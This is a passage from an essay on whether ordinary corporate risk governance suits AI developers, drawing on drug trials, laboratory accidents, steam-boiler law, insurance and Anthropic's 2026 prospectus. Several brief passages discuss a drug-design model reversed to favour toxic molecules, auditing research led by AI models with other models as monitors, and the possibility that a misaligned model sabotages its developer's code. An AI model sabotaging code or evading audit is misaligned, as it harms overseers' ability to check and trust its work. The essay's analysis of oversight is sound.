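| Enterprise risk management | Hoyt and Liebenberg on American insurers; Andersen and colleagues on large Danish companies | Market value; financial performance | Low for risk; moderate for an association with company value |

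## Whether a focus on research changes the result

Schuett doubted that findings from other industries carry over to companies that focus on research. He may have had in mind that researchers try things nobody has done before, while a bank's risk officer can compare each new loan with many similar earlier ones. Drug companies and chemistry laboratories also do research, and their experience shows which ordinary controls still work there.

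### How research could weaken controls

The pump maker's engineers know what a software update should do before they write it, so they can write the tests in advance. A researcher who trains an AI model by a new method runs the experiment to find out what the method produces. The risk team can ask her to test for known dangers, but it can't set a pass mark for an ability that nobody expects.

Research can also do harm before there is a product, but most companies put their strictest checks just before a release. Thieves can steal a model the company never meant to sell, and an experimental agent with internet access can damage other people's computers. Criminals can also use a published method without being customers. Schuett partly allows for this by suggesting that the first line could adopt a policy on publishing potentially harmful research.

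Such a hazard can arise easily. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that a small company in North Carolina used to design medicines. The model normally penalised molecules that were likely to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers reversed the penalty so that the model favoured toxic molecules. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and there was no product for anyone to check before release.

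They also admitted that they had worked in the field for years without considering such misuse. They had thought of toxicity as a defect in a medicine and of chemical weapons as other people's concern. This is a problem for a scheme that relies on researchers to own risks. If the research lead at the bottom of Schuett's organisation chart doesn't think a danger is her responsibility, the area manager and the chief scientific officer above her may never hear about it.

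### Stricter governance and innovation

Several studies examine whether stricter governance changes how much research companies do and what kind. *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) examines the law that the US Congress passed in 2002, after Enron collapsed. The law gave independent directors a larger role, exposed directors and officers to more liability and tightened the rules on internal controls. After it took effect, risk-taking by American companies declined relative to comparable companies abroad, on measures that included spending on research and investment. The decline varied with a company's size, its board structure before the law and its research spending.

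The comparison with foreign companies helps rule out worldwide causes, such as the fall in technology shares. But the law changed many things at once, so the study can't show how much of the decline came from internal controls rather than directors' fear of lawsuits. "Risk-taking" also means something different here than in a discussion of AI safety. A company that abandons a promising medicine and one that abandons a dangerous experiment both count as taking less risk, though the public would probably regret only the first decision.

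Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017), in *Independent boards and innovation*, studied patenting at companies that had to move to boards with a majority of independent directors because regulations changed. These companies then obtained more patents, and later patents cited their work more often in total. But they concentrated on familiar and crowded areas of technology, and most of the additional citations went to patents of middling importance. The numbers of highly cited and uncited patents did not change significantly.

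Suppose a company used to obtain ten patents a year, of which two were breakthroughs, three were failures and five were modest improvements. Under the new board it obtains fourteen, and the four additional patents are all modest improvements. The company has become more cautious on average without losing a breakthrough. If AI companies responded the same way, independent directors would not stop their most ambitious research, and so would not remove its dangers.

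The clearest evidence of a drawback comes from Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011), in *The costs of intense board monitoring*. They classed a board as monitoring intensely if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three main monitoring committees, which deal with audit, pay and nominations. These boards were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results, paid executives less excess compensation and allowed less manipulation of earnings. But their companies also made worse acquisitions and innovated less. The harm to company value appeared to outweigh the benefit, especially where innovation was an important source of value.

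Companies in difficulty may need closer monitoring and also have less money for research, so the monitoring may not have caused all of the decline. If monitoring did cause some of it, one explanation is that directors who spend time supervising have less time to advise. An AI company could give risk oversight to directors who sit on no other monitoring committee. This would protect the other directors' time, though it might leave them knowing less about risk.

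These three studies are mostly about how governance affects research, whereas Schuett's doubt is about the reverse. Faleye and colleagues come closer to addressing it. They found that the balance of costs and benefits was worse at companies that depend on innovation. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that internal auditors' operational work was associated with higher profits only at companies that competed on cost. Both results suggest that ordinary governance is worth less to the shareholders of a research company, but neither study measured whether it prevents fewer accidents there.

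### Accidents in chemistry laboratories

Chemistry allows a more direct test, because universities and companies do similar work under different management. An industrial chemist's manager can stop an experiment, and the manager's career may suffer after an accident. A university professor usually runs a laboratory much more independently. If research itself made controls ineffective, accidents should be about as common in both places.

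Chemists often repeat the claim that researchers are 11 times more likely to be hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. James Kaufman, who founded the Laboratory Safety Institute, which trains people in laboratory safety, has put the difference at 10 to 50 times. Neither figure is reliable enough to show the size of the gap. American employers have to record injuries to employees, but many people in university laboratories are students. Federal workplace rules generally do not cover students or, in many states, the staff of public universities. National statistics for universities also combine laboratory workers with librarians and office workers, who rarely handle hazardous chemicals.

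The choice of whom to count can greatly change an injury rate. If 2,000 people work in a university's laboratories and 40 of them are hurt in a year, the true rate is 2 percent. Now suppose that 500 of the 2,000 are employees, and that 10 of the 40 injured are. Dividing all 40 injuries by the number of employees gives 8 percent, four times the true rate. Dividing the employees' 10 injuries by everyone in the laboratories gives 0.5 percent, a quarter of the true rate.

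Even a perfect count would not isolate the effect of management, because students have less experience than industrial chemists and their work may be less routine. *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) concludes that the field is still underdeveloped and lacks basic data. University laboratories may well be more dangerous than company ones, but the figures cannot be used to estimate how much better a company's controls work.

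Investigations of single accidents reveal more about how controls fail. In January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University was preparing a nickel compound for a project on explosives. His supervisors had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but he and another student made about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. The compound exploded while he was breaking up lumps, and he lost three fingers and injured an eye.

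The US Chemical Safety Board (2011), which investigates chemical accidents, found in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* that the university had no formal way to pass such limits on to students. Earlier near-misses in the same research group had not led to adequate changes. Some professors felt that safety inspections infringed their academic freedom, and the safety staff lacked the authority to overrule them. The Board advised universities to have their laboratory inspectors report to someone who can order improvements.

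A fire at the University of California, Los Angeles, in December 2008 fits the same pattern. Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant, was not wearing a protective coat while handling a chemical that ignites in air, and she later died of her burns. According to the Los Angeles Times in 2009, the university's inspectors, who were the second line, had noted about two months earlier that people in that laboratory were working without coats. Nobody had made the laboratory, which was the first line, correct the problem.

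The people in charge at Texas Tech knew enough to set a limit, and the inspectors in Los Angeles knew that people needed lab coats, so these accidents do not support the idea that research is too unpredictable to control. They support the worry about ownership, since the professors had the power to enforce the rules and did not use it. An AI company whose safety staff can only advise its leading researchers would have the same weakness, even if its organisation chart looked correct. However, the company could tell its researchers that obeying a safety limit is part of the job, which universities find difficult to do.

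### How drug companies oversee trials

When a drug company first tests a medicine in people, nobody knows whether it will help or harm them. Drug companies and regulators deal with this by setting rules in advance for how the experiment is run, not for what its result must be. A written protocol states who may take part, what dose they receive, what doctors will measure and when the experiment must stop.

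In the US, an institutional review board has to approve the protocol before a trial begins. The board must have at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may provide information but may not take part in the decision. The investigators cannot change the protocol without the board's approval, except to remove an immediate danger to the participants.

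The rules also make the investigator who runs the trial responsible for the participants' safety, and the investigator signs a statement accepting this. The company has seven days to report an unexpected death that the drug may have caused. A researcher therefore cannot treat safety as another department's job, the attitude that caused trouble in the university laboratories.

Large trials often have a further check, a data monitoring committee. In many trials, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is receiving the new drug, so that their hopes don't influence the results, but the committee sees the results for each group while the trial is under way. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) advises that the committee's members be independent of the company and that the people running the trial not see these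 interim comparisons. The committee can recommend ending the trial, but the company decides whether to do so.

Pfizer had spent roughly $800 million on torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, when the committee monitoring its main trial found too many deaths among patients taking it. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006, days after its chief executive had praised the drug to investors. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports 93 deaths among patients who received torcetrapib and 59 in a comparison group of almost the same size. The committee that examined the interim results did not include the people with most reason to hope the drug would succeed.

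The Pfizer case is a good example of an independent check that worked on research whose outcome nobody could predict. But one success does not show how often such committees save lives, and Pfizer might have noticed the deaths without one. The check relied on a comparison group and an outcome that was easy to count, and AI researchers seldom have either. A committee watching the training of a new model might see better scores on hacking tests, with no agreed score at which the danger outweighs the benefit.

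Independent approval also fails when the reviewers know too little. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody never before given to humans. A regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial, and the dose was a small fraction of what had seemed safe in animals. Within hours all six were seriously ill and their organs began to fail, though they survived. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) describe the case in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412*.

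The staff had started the infusions about ten minutes apart, too quickly to see how one volunteer reacted before treating the next. An expert group that the British government set up afterwards recommended leaving more time between the first volunteers. Staff can follow that advice without being able to predict what a drug will do, and if the first person falls ill, the other five are unharmed.

AI companies could apply the same principle to experiments. Before a training run, a research lead could write down what tools the model may use, whether it can reach the internet, which results would make her stop the run and who else can stop it. She could start a new agent on one isolated machine before giving it access to a hundred. Somebody outside her team would approve the plan and any change to it. This approach would depend on safeguards that can contain the model, just as a drug trial depends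 on doctors being able to stop the infusions, but she wouldn't need to know in advance what the model will be capable of.

Drug companies can also concentrate their strictest oversight on trials because a molecule in a test tube rarely harms anyone. AI companies have no equally clear point at which research begins to put outsiders at risk. They would have to decide which experiments need approval, perhaps based on the model's abilities and its access to other systems, and they would sometimes get this wrong. Applying the full procedure to every small experiment would be safer in theory, but researchers would soon fill in the forms without thinking.

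### How much of an AI company is research

In 2022, Schuett described OpenAI and DeepMind as medium-sized research labs. AI companies have since acquired far more customers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to prepare to sell shares to the public, and amended it on 2 November. According to Financial Express, the company's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

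Its total costs fell sharply relative to revenue. Its operating losses imply that costs were 8.7 times revenue in 2024 (a loss of $2.98 billion), 2.8 times in 2025 ($8.06 billion) and 1.04 times in the first half of 2026 ($693 million). These ratios are an upper limit on research intensity, because total costs also include serving customers, marketing and administration.

Published breakdowns narrow the range. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about $15 of every $100 of revenue on serving customers and about $19 on partner fees and marketing. Total costs were $104 for every $100 of revenue, so no more than about $70 can have gone to research. For the lower end, the outlet estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion, or $36 of every $100 of revenue, on computing for training, research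 and internal use. Some of the internal use may be unrelated to research, but the estimate also leaves out researchers' pay.

Research intensity was therefore probably between 36 and 70 percent. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives roughly 100 to 190 percent. Tom's Hardware also reports that research and development costs rose about fivefold between the two periods, while revenue rose fourteenfold, so research intensity fell by nearly two-thirds.

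OpenAI was in a similar position in 2025. The news site The Information reported that in the first half of that year OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion, spent $6.7 billion on research and development, and made an operating loss of $7.8 billion. Mint notes that OpenAI's losses deepened in 2026, while Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter. OpenAI filed its listing plans confidentially, so it has no public prospectus to compare.

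*Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (US Congressional Budget Office, 2021) provides a benchmark for research spending at ordinary companies. Drug companies spent about a quarter of their net revenue on research and development in 2019, and the share in software and semiconductors had stayed below 18 percent.

| Company or industry | Period | Total costs as a multiple of revenue | Research as a share of revenue |
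|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | 2.8 | About 100–190% (estimate) |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | 1.04 | About 36–70% (estimate) |
| OpenAI | First half of 2025 | 2.8 | About 156% |
| Drug companies | 2019 | Not compared | About 25% |
| Software and semiconductor companies | To 2019 | Not compared | Below 18% |

By this measure, Anthropic was still more focused on research in 2026 than a typical drug company, though much less so than a year earlier, because revenue had grown faster than research spending. Its estimated spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose from $1.20 billion to $5.93 billion, and the share of all computing costs rose from about half to two-thirds. A risk officer who watched only research intensity would conclude that the company was becoming more ordinary, even though its researchers had several times as much computing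 power for experiments.

A rise in total costs can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's costs rose from 0.92 times revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.03 times in the third, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity and $2 billion of charges for a donation programme. The donations are not research, and the short-term capacity may have served customers.

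Companies also count very different kinds of work as research. They usually include the cost of training a model they intend to sell in research and development, although this training resembles building a product. Epoch AI (2025), a research institute, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* that OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments and other development work, not for the final training of the models it released. If this is typical, a company that checks only the models it is about to release does not check most of its research.

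AI companies also differ from one another. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported spending $49.3 billion on research and development in 2024, or 14 percent of its $350 billion revenue. That share is ordinary for a software company and is weak evidence about DeepMind itself. Schuett's argument about research focus therefore applies more to DeepMind's projects than to Alphabet as a whole. Alphabet's existing internal auditors could provide the independence that a research lab needs, as long as they had access to the lab and understood its work.

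Commercial success makes some controls easier to apply. A company with large customers has contracts, complaints and records of failures that an auditor can examine. It also has more to lose from a scandal. But it has less reason to slow down if its income depends on staying ahead, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic regards frequent releases as inherent to doing so.

If Anthropic's board halted an experiment, the company would still have to pay for the computing power it had contracted. By early November it had committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Mint describes most of its capacity agreements as impossible to cancel. However, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats its computing power as one pool and has had more demand from customers than it can meet. It could use the idle chips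 to serve paying customers, so a pause might cost less in the short term than the size of the contracts suggests.

Investors and outside researchers also can't see how much of this spending goes to safety. NDTV Profit reports that an early version of the prospectus did not disclose the amount and described the returns on it as unclear. A drug company's accounts don't show the cost of its monitoring committees separately either. But an AI company's directors should at least know whether the safety budget keeps pace with the experiments it is meant to cover, and an internal auditor could check this without understanding the science.

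### When a model leads the research

AI companies increasingly differ from other research companies because their own products do part of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. The figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, and the company has an interest in the result. According to Financial Express, Anthropic also told investors that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September.

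A model can write most of the code while a human still chooses every experiment. Leading a project is a larger change, because the model then makes some of the decisions for which Schuett would hold a research lead responsible. A model cannot be held responsible in the same way. The board can question a research lead, withhold her promotion or dismiss her. It can retrain a model or switch it off, but the prospect of losing a job does not give the model a reason to take care.

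The simplest answer is to keep a person as the owner of every project, even if models do the work. But that person may know much less about the project than research leads used to. Suppose a lead divides a 40-hour week among ten projects, giving each four hours. If models run the experiments, she can take on forty projects, but each gets only one hour. She is still the accountable person for each project on the organisation chart, but she now reads summaries instead of results. She depends on the models for information much as directors depend on executives.

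A company could limit how many projects one person may own, or require that person to approve particular steps, such as giving an agent new access. Either rule would reduce the speed that makes the models attractive. Anthropic also has many new employees to teach. According to Financial Express, its staff grew by about 170 percent in a year, to about 5,300 at the end of September, so at least three in five of them joined during that year. New employees may not know when they are allowed to stop an experiment, or whom to tell.

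Research by models could be easier to audit in one respect, because a company can record every instruction an agent receives and every command it runs, whereas human researchers try many things without writing them down. An auditor could select experiments at random and check whether each stayed within its approved limits and when a person last intervened. At Texas Tech, nobody had a comparable record of how much explosive the students were making.

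There may be too many records for people to read, so the auditor would probably need an AI model to search them. If she used the same model that led the research, it might miss the same mistakes in the audit that it missed in the research, so the IIA's ban on auditing one's own recent work makes sense here too. She could use a different developer's model, plant known violations in the records to see whether the model finds them, and read a sample herself. None of these checks would be complete, but the board would learn more from them together than from the research model's own account of its work.

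The speed of AI research is a harder problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports that the company also warns in the filing that AI-assisted research could advance its models' capabilities faster than it can develop safety measures to match. Drug trials are safer when doctors wait after treating the first volunteer. The equivalent for an AI company would be to wait for people to examine one generation of models before it helps build the next. Directors can impose this delay only if someone tells them before the next experiment starts.

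## Whether the breadth of AI risk changes the result

Schuett's other reason for doubt was that AI is a general-purpose technology, so it can do harm in more ways than other products can. The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg gave the standard account of such technologies in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (1992; journal version 1995). Its most important point for risk is that the industries using such a technology make further inventions with it. A factory owner who bought electric motors saved on energy and could also rearrange his whole factory, and the maker of the motors had no say in how he did it. AI developers also sell a product that their customers develop further, and some customers will do this badly.

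Schuett cites *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) to show that AI is such a technology. The paper studies how steam, electricity and computing affected productivity. Their effects were large but took a long time to appear. According to the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), Crafts found that steam did almost nothing for British productivity before 1830. Electricity had its big effect in the United States about 40 years after Thomas Edison began distributing power in New York in 1882.

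Crafts was writing about productivity, not accidents, and he called AI only "potentially" a general-purpose technology. Schuett, not Crafts, infers many kinds of harm from many uses, and that doesn't necessarily follow. Steam engines drove pumps, looms and boats, but the worst accident most of them could cause was a burst boiler.

Economists also disagree about whether AI is a general-purpose technology. The IMF (2025) published the view that it probably is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) asks whether it might be more like the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everybody had one. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) argues that people applied the label too quickly and that AI is better described as a large technical system. A board of directors needs to know what harm people can do with the model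 it is about to release, and that doesn't depend on how AI will affect growth, so the board can leave this dispute to economists.

### Many kinds of harm from one product

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combines many earlier lists into seven main categories, including discrimination, misinformation, and harm to the economy and the environment.

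Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to list risk factors for investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, whereas SpaceX used 38 of more than 250. Some of Anthropic's risks are ordinary, such as losing key staff, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, also quotes warnings about cyberattacks, misuse in biology, the concentration of power and wealth, and models that take harmful actions by themselves.

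The number of pages is a poor measure of breadth. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Mowshowitz finds much of the prospectus repetitive, and complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. The risks listed are also those that could hurt shareholders. The list is still useful as one developer's own account of the range of risks it faces, and Anthropic had little to gain by inventing them.

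Such a list adds work for the first line, the managers who own the risks. The head of pump software knows that her product delivers insulin, but a manager at an AI developer may have customers in law, teaching and medicine, and she learns about some uses only after something has gone wrong. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that it cannot guarantee it will detect and prevent every harmful use of its models.

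The second line, which supplies expertise, is hard to staff because one release can raise questions about viruses, network security and the mental health of teenagers, and no risk officer understands all of these. Anthropic had about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and economic effects, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Sixty teams can study many subjects, but their findings are hard to compare. If the board can fund one more team, it has to weigh a likely rise in fraud against a small chance of a pandemic, and no specialist in either subject can make that comparison for it.

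Some harms have no natural owner in the company. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, notes that general-purpose technologies have typically transformed economies, armies and politics, though gradually. Anthropic expects economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies caused, and has committed $200 million to work with governments on such changes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A company can pay for research on unemployment, but it can't make a manager accountable for the unemployment rate, because the rate also depends on the company's rivals, its customers and the government.

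Breadth also means that one fault can affect many places at once. Suppose 1,000 clinics check prescriptions with 1,000 different programs, each with a 1 percent chance of failing badly in a given year. About ten clinics will have a failure in a typical year, and thirty failures would be extraordinary. If all the clinics instead use the same AI model, which also has a 1 percent chance of failing, the average is still ten failures a year. But in 99 years out of 100 there are no failures, and in the other year every clinic has one, so patients can't go to another clinic nearby. A risk officer who reported only the average to the board would leave out this difference.

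Ordinary software has already caused failures of this kind. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day.

### Steam boilers

Many industries used early steam engines, which were dangerous in all of them, and Americans took most of a century to agree on rules, starting with steamboats. In 1838 a boiler explosion destroyed the *Moselle* near the Ohio shore. According to the best estimates in Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 117 of the more than 300 passengers survived. Congress passed a law that year requiring periodic inspections, but the law achieved little. In the eight months before Congress strengthened it in August 1852, seven boiler explosions on steamboats killed more than 700 people, according to the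 encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

The new act set standards for boiler construction and operating pressure. Operators of passenger steamboats needed a licence, and the Treasury hired inspectors. The U.S. Congress made vessel owners liable to penalties, and a boat could not get its papers until it complied. Explosions killed 80 people in 1860, the fewest in any year since the act took effect, according to Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860*.

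That is weak evidence for inspection, because it compares the best year after the act with the dreadful months that led to it. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, by Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, makes a fairer comparison by adjusting for how many people travelled and how far. It finds that the act sharply reduced explosions at first, but that boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile before Congress acted. It suggests that the government may have done more good by funding research on boilers and publishing the results than by regulating.

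Inspectors could also misjudge what would work on a boat. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the engineers who ran the boilers resisted a patented safety guard that the Treasury introduced. The engineers may have been protecting their habits, but they also knew how the engines behaved on a river.

Factories had no such law. In the 19th century, no American state had a legal code for boilers, according to *Engineering History* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Insurers took on some of the inspection work instead, and they had good reason to, because they would have to pay if an insured boiler burst. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after an explosion destroyed the steamboat *Sultana*, as Design World recounts.

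Voluntary inspection did not end boiler explosions. Hartford counted 170 in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The largest group, 47, happened in sawmills and other woodworking mills. The total is uncertain, since ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 for the same year. Neither figure separates insured boilers from uninsured ones, so the totals don't show how much Hartford's inspectors helped.

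In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. ASME began work on a boiler code in 1911 and published the 114-page code in 1915. The first federal law on steamboats had passed 77 years earlier.

This history bears on Schuett's doubt because the fault in boilers was much the same everywhere, even though the harm depended heavily on where the boiler was. The explosions of 1880 killed an average of 1.5 people each, while the seven steamboat explosions before the 1852 act killed about 100 each. Those seven were exceptional disasters, so the real difference was surely smaller, but an explosion is plainly worse on a crowded boat than in a sawmill. Since the fault varied little, engineers could write one code for boilers without knowing what each would power, and leave Congress to decide how many lifeboats a steamer needed.

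Makers and users also shared the duty. The maker had to build a sound boiler, the owner had to keep it in repair, and the engineer had to run it at a safe pressure. Even a sound boiler could kill people if a captain in a hurry overloaded it.

### Electrical products

Organised testing of electrical goods began sooner. In 1894, twelve years after Edison began supplying electricity to New York, the engineer William Merrill opened a laboratory in Chicago with money from fire insurers, who were paying for damage from bad wiring. It grew into Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on American appliances. A national wiring code followed in 1897.

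Power companies did not have to foresee every appliance people might plug in. Manufacturers sent appliances to a laboratory for testing, electricians wired buildings according to the code, and fuses cut the current if either had made a mistake. This worked because dangerous overloads all involve too much current, and a fuse can respond to that whatever the appliance is.

AI has no exact equivalent of a fuse. A filter that stops a model from explaining nerve agents won't stop it from rejecting qualified job applicants because of their age. The nearest equivalents to a fuse are safeguards that cover many uses at once, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, recording what agents do, and being able to switch a model off. A developer can build these without a complete list of uses. But they mostly limit how far a harm spreads or how long it lasts, and many harms are over before anyone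 tries to switch the model off.

### Developers and the companies that use their models

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity, will spread only as fast as people and organisations can change. They assign much of the safety work to the companies that put AI to use. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or a marketing department. An email provider can see who sent the message and where its links lead, so it is better placed to stop the crime, whichever tool the criminal used.

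If they are right, the breadth of AI risk is much less of an obstacle to borrowing governance from other industries than Schuett feared. The developer would not need experts in every kind of harm, because its customers already employ them. A bank that uses a model to assess loans has a risk officer who understands loans and internal auditors who can check her work. The findings about banks would then apply to banks' use of AI with little change.

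Other people think that some dangers lie in the model itself. The clearest case is a developer's use of its own models, where nobody downstream will catch a mistake. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour in such use could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of later models. Misuse is harder to classify, because a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon is in a sense the model's user, but has no compliance staff to check how he uses it.

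Narayanan and Kapoor's side has a good reply about misuse. The terrorist still has to obtain materials, and a company that sells DNA to order can check what he is buying. That check works even if he uses a model with public weights, which no developer can take back. A model that refuses to help him may also refuse to help a vaccine researcher. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, told CBS News that a capability that helps someone make a biological weapon is usually the same one that helps make vaccines.

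The best counterargument is that downstream defences work only where somebody has built them, which takes time. Americans had decades to work out who should inspect boilers, and thousands of people died in explosions in the meantime. AI companies now gain customers within months, which leaves less time to build defences. If 10,000 companies use a model with a dangerous flaw and 99 percent of them guard against it, a hundred remain exposed, whereas the developer could repair the flaw once for everybody. Customers also can't inspect how the developer trained the model, so they may not know that there is anything to guard against.

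The two positions can be combined. A sensible way to divide responsibility is by who could notice a given danger in time and who has the power to stop it. The bank would then be responsible for unfair loan decisions, and the developer for a model that sabotages the developer's code. Several parties would share responsibility for preventing biological weapons, and each should assume that the others will sometimes fail. Steamboat law already worked roughly like this, setting standards for the boiler and requiring a licence for the person running it.

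This division leaves the developer with fewer risks to manage, but they include most of the worst ones. A bank's experience is least useful for these risks, because no bank has had to manage them.

### Insurance

Insurers did much of the early inspection of boilers and electrical goods because they paid for the damage. AI developers may not get the same help. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have the "capacity or expertise" to cover the losses from a catastrophic incident, CBS News reports. For risk governance, expertise matters at least as much as financial capacity. The insurer Hartford could send inspectors who understood boilers, but an insurer can't tell an AI developer what to fix if it doesn't know how to judge the model.

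Insurance cover for AI companies already looks small beside the claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case and that its insurance did not cover the full amount. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses however large they become. These can shift back to the developer some of the risk that its customers would otherwise carry.

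The market for AI insurance may still grow. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares it with the market for insurance against cyberattacks. Older policies covered cyberattacks without mentioning them. Insurers then began to exclude them, and a separate market eventually developed. Insurers are already writing exclusions for AI and selling special policies for it.

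This is encouraging for common losses, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices, because insurers can learn from many small claims. It is less encouraging for the fault shared by the clinics in the example. An insurer with enough money for thirty claims would do well for decades, then go bankrupt in the year all 1,000 clinics claimed. A developer's board should therefore not expect an insurer to warn it about its largest risks, and has more need of its own auditors.

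Anthropic could also suffer from an incident it did not cause. According to Boston 25 News, the company tells investors that a serious failure of any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Each developer therefore has some reason to care about its rivals' safety, although it has no authority over their practices.

### Companies that already manage broad risks

Companies in other industries have also faced many kinds of risk at once. General Electric, for example, once combined jet engines, medical scanners and lending in one company. It didn't need one person who understood all three, because each division had its own managers and specialists, and auditors from headquarters could visit any of them. This arrangement works as long as problems stay within one division, but in 2008 General Electric's lending business endangered the whole company. An AI developer has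 more reason to worry about this, since all its products may depend on the same model.

Chemical makers are closer to AI developers in the breadth of their products' uses. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists chemical engineering among past general-purpose technologies. A company that sells chlorine can't supervise every waterworks and plastics factory that buys it, so it sends a safety data sheet that describes the hazards and what to do after a spill. Governments also restrict who may buy the chemicals that go into weapons. A developer could similarly document its models and check customers who want the most dangerous capabilities. But chlorine's hazards stay the same from year to year, whereas a developer has to rewrite its documentation for every model, and IT Masters Mag reports that Anthropic can't be sure of correctly identifying which capabilities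 to restrict.

Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have the most relevant experience of shared faults. One hurricane can produce claims under hundreds of contracts that looked unrelated when the reinsurer signed them. Reinsurers therefore add up what a single event would cost them across all their contracts and limit the total. An AI developer could similarly list the hospitals, banks and utilities that depend on the same model and estimate what would happen if it failed at all of them at once, without knowing why it would fail.

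Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are perhaps the best match. They have customers in nearly every industry, and their contracts usually make the provider responsible for protecting the buildings and machines and the customer responsible for controlling who can log in. They also tend to release updates to a few machines first, to limit the damage from a bad one. Several of them, including Google and Microsoft, also develop AI and could apply this experience to it. But a staged release will not reveal a danger that takes months to appear, and a customer can't protect itself against a weakness in the model that the developer hasn't found.

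These companies show that a firm can organise itself to deal with broad risks. They don't show how well this protects the public, and the chemical industry has had terrible accidents. But large companies would have little reason to centralise any of their risk governance if breadth alone made it useless.

### Which tasks become harder

The breadth of AI risk causes the most trouble for tasks that require detailed knowledge of the risks, and much less for tasks that depend on independence or authority. For example, an auditor who checks whether engineers ran the required tests can sample releases whether the model has ten uses or ten thousand. She learns less from the sample about harm outside the company, but the board can still use it to see whether people follow the company's own rules.

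| Governance task | Effect of breadth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the risks | Much harder | Customers keep inventing uses that the developer has not considered |
| Staffing the second line | Much harder | Each kind of harm needs its own specialists |
| Setting a limit on total risk | Much harder | Harms have no common scale, and one fault can cause many of them at once |
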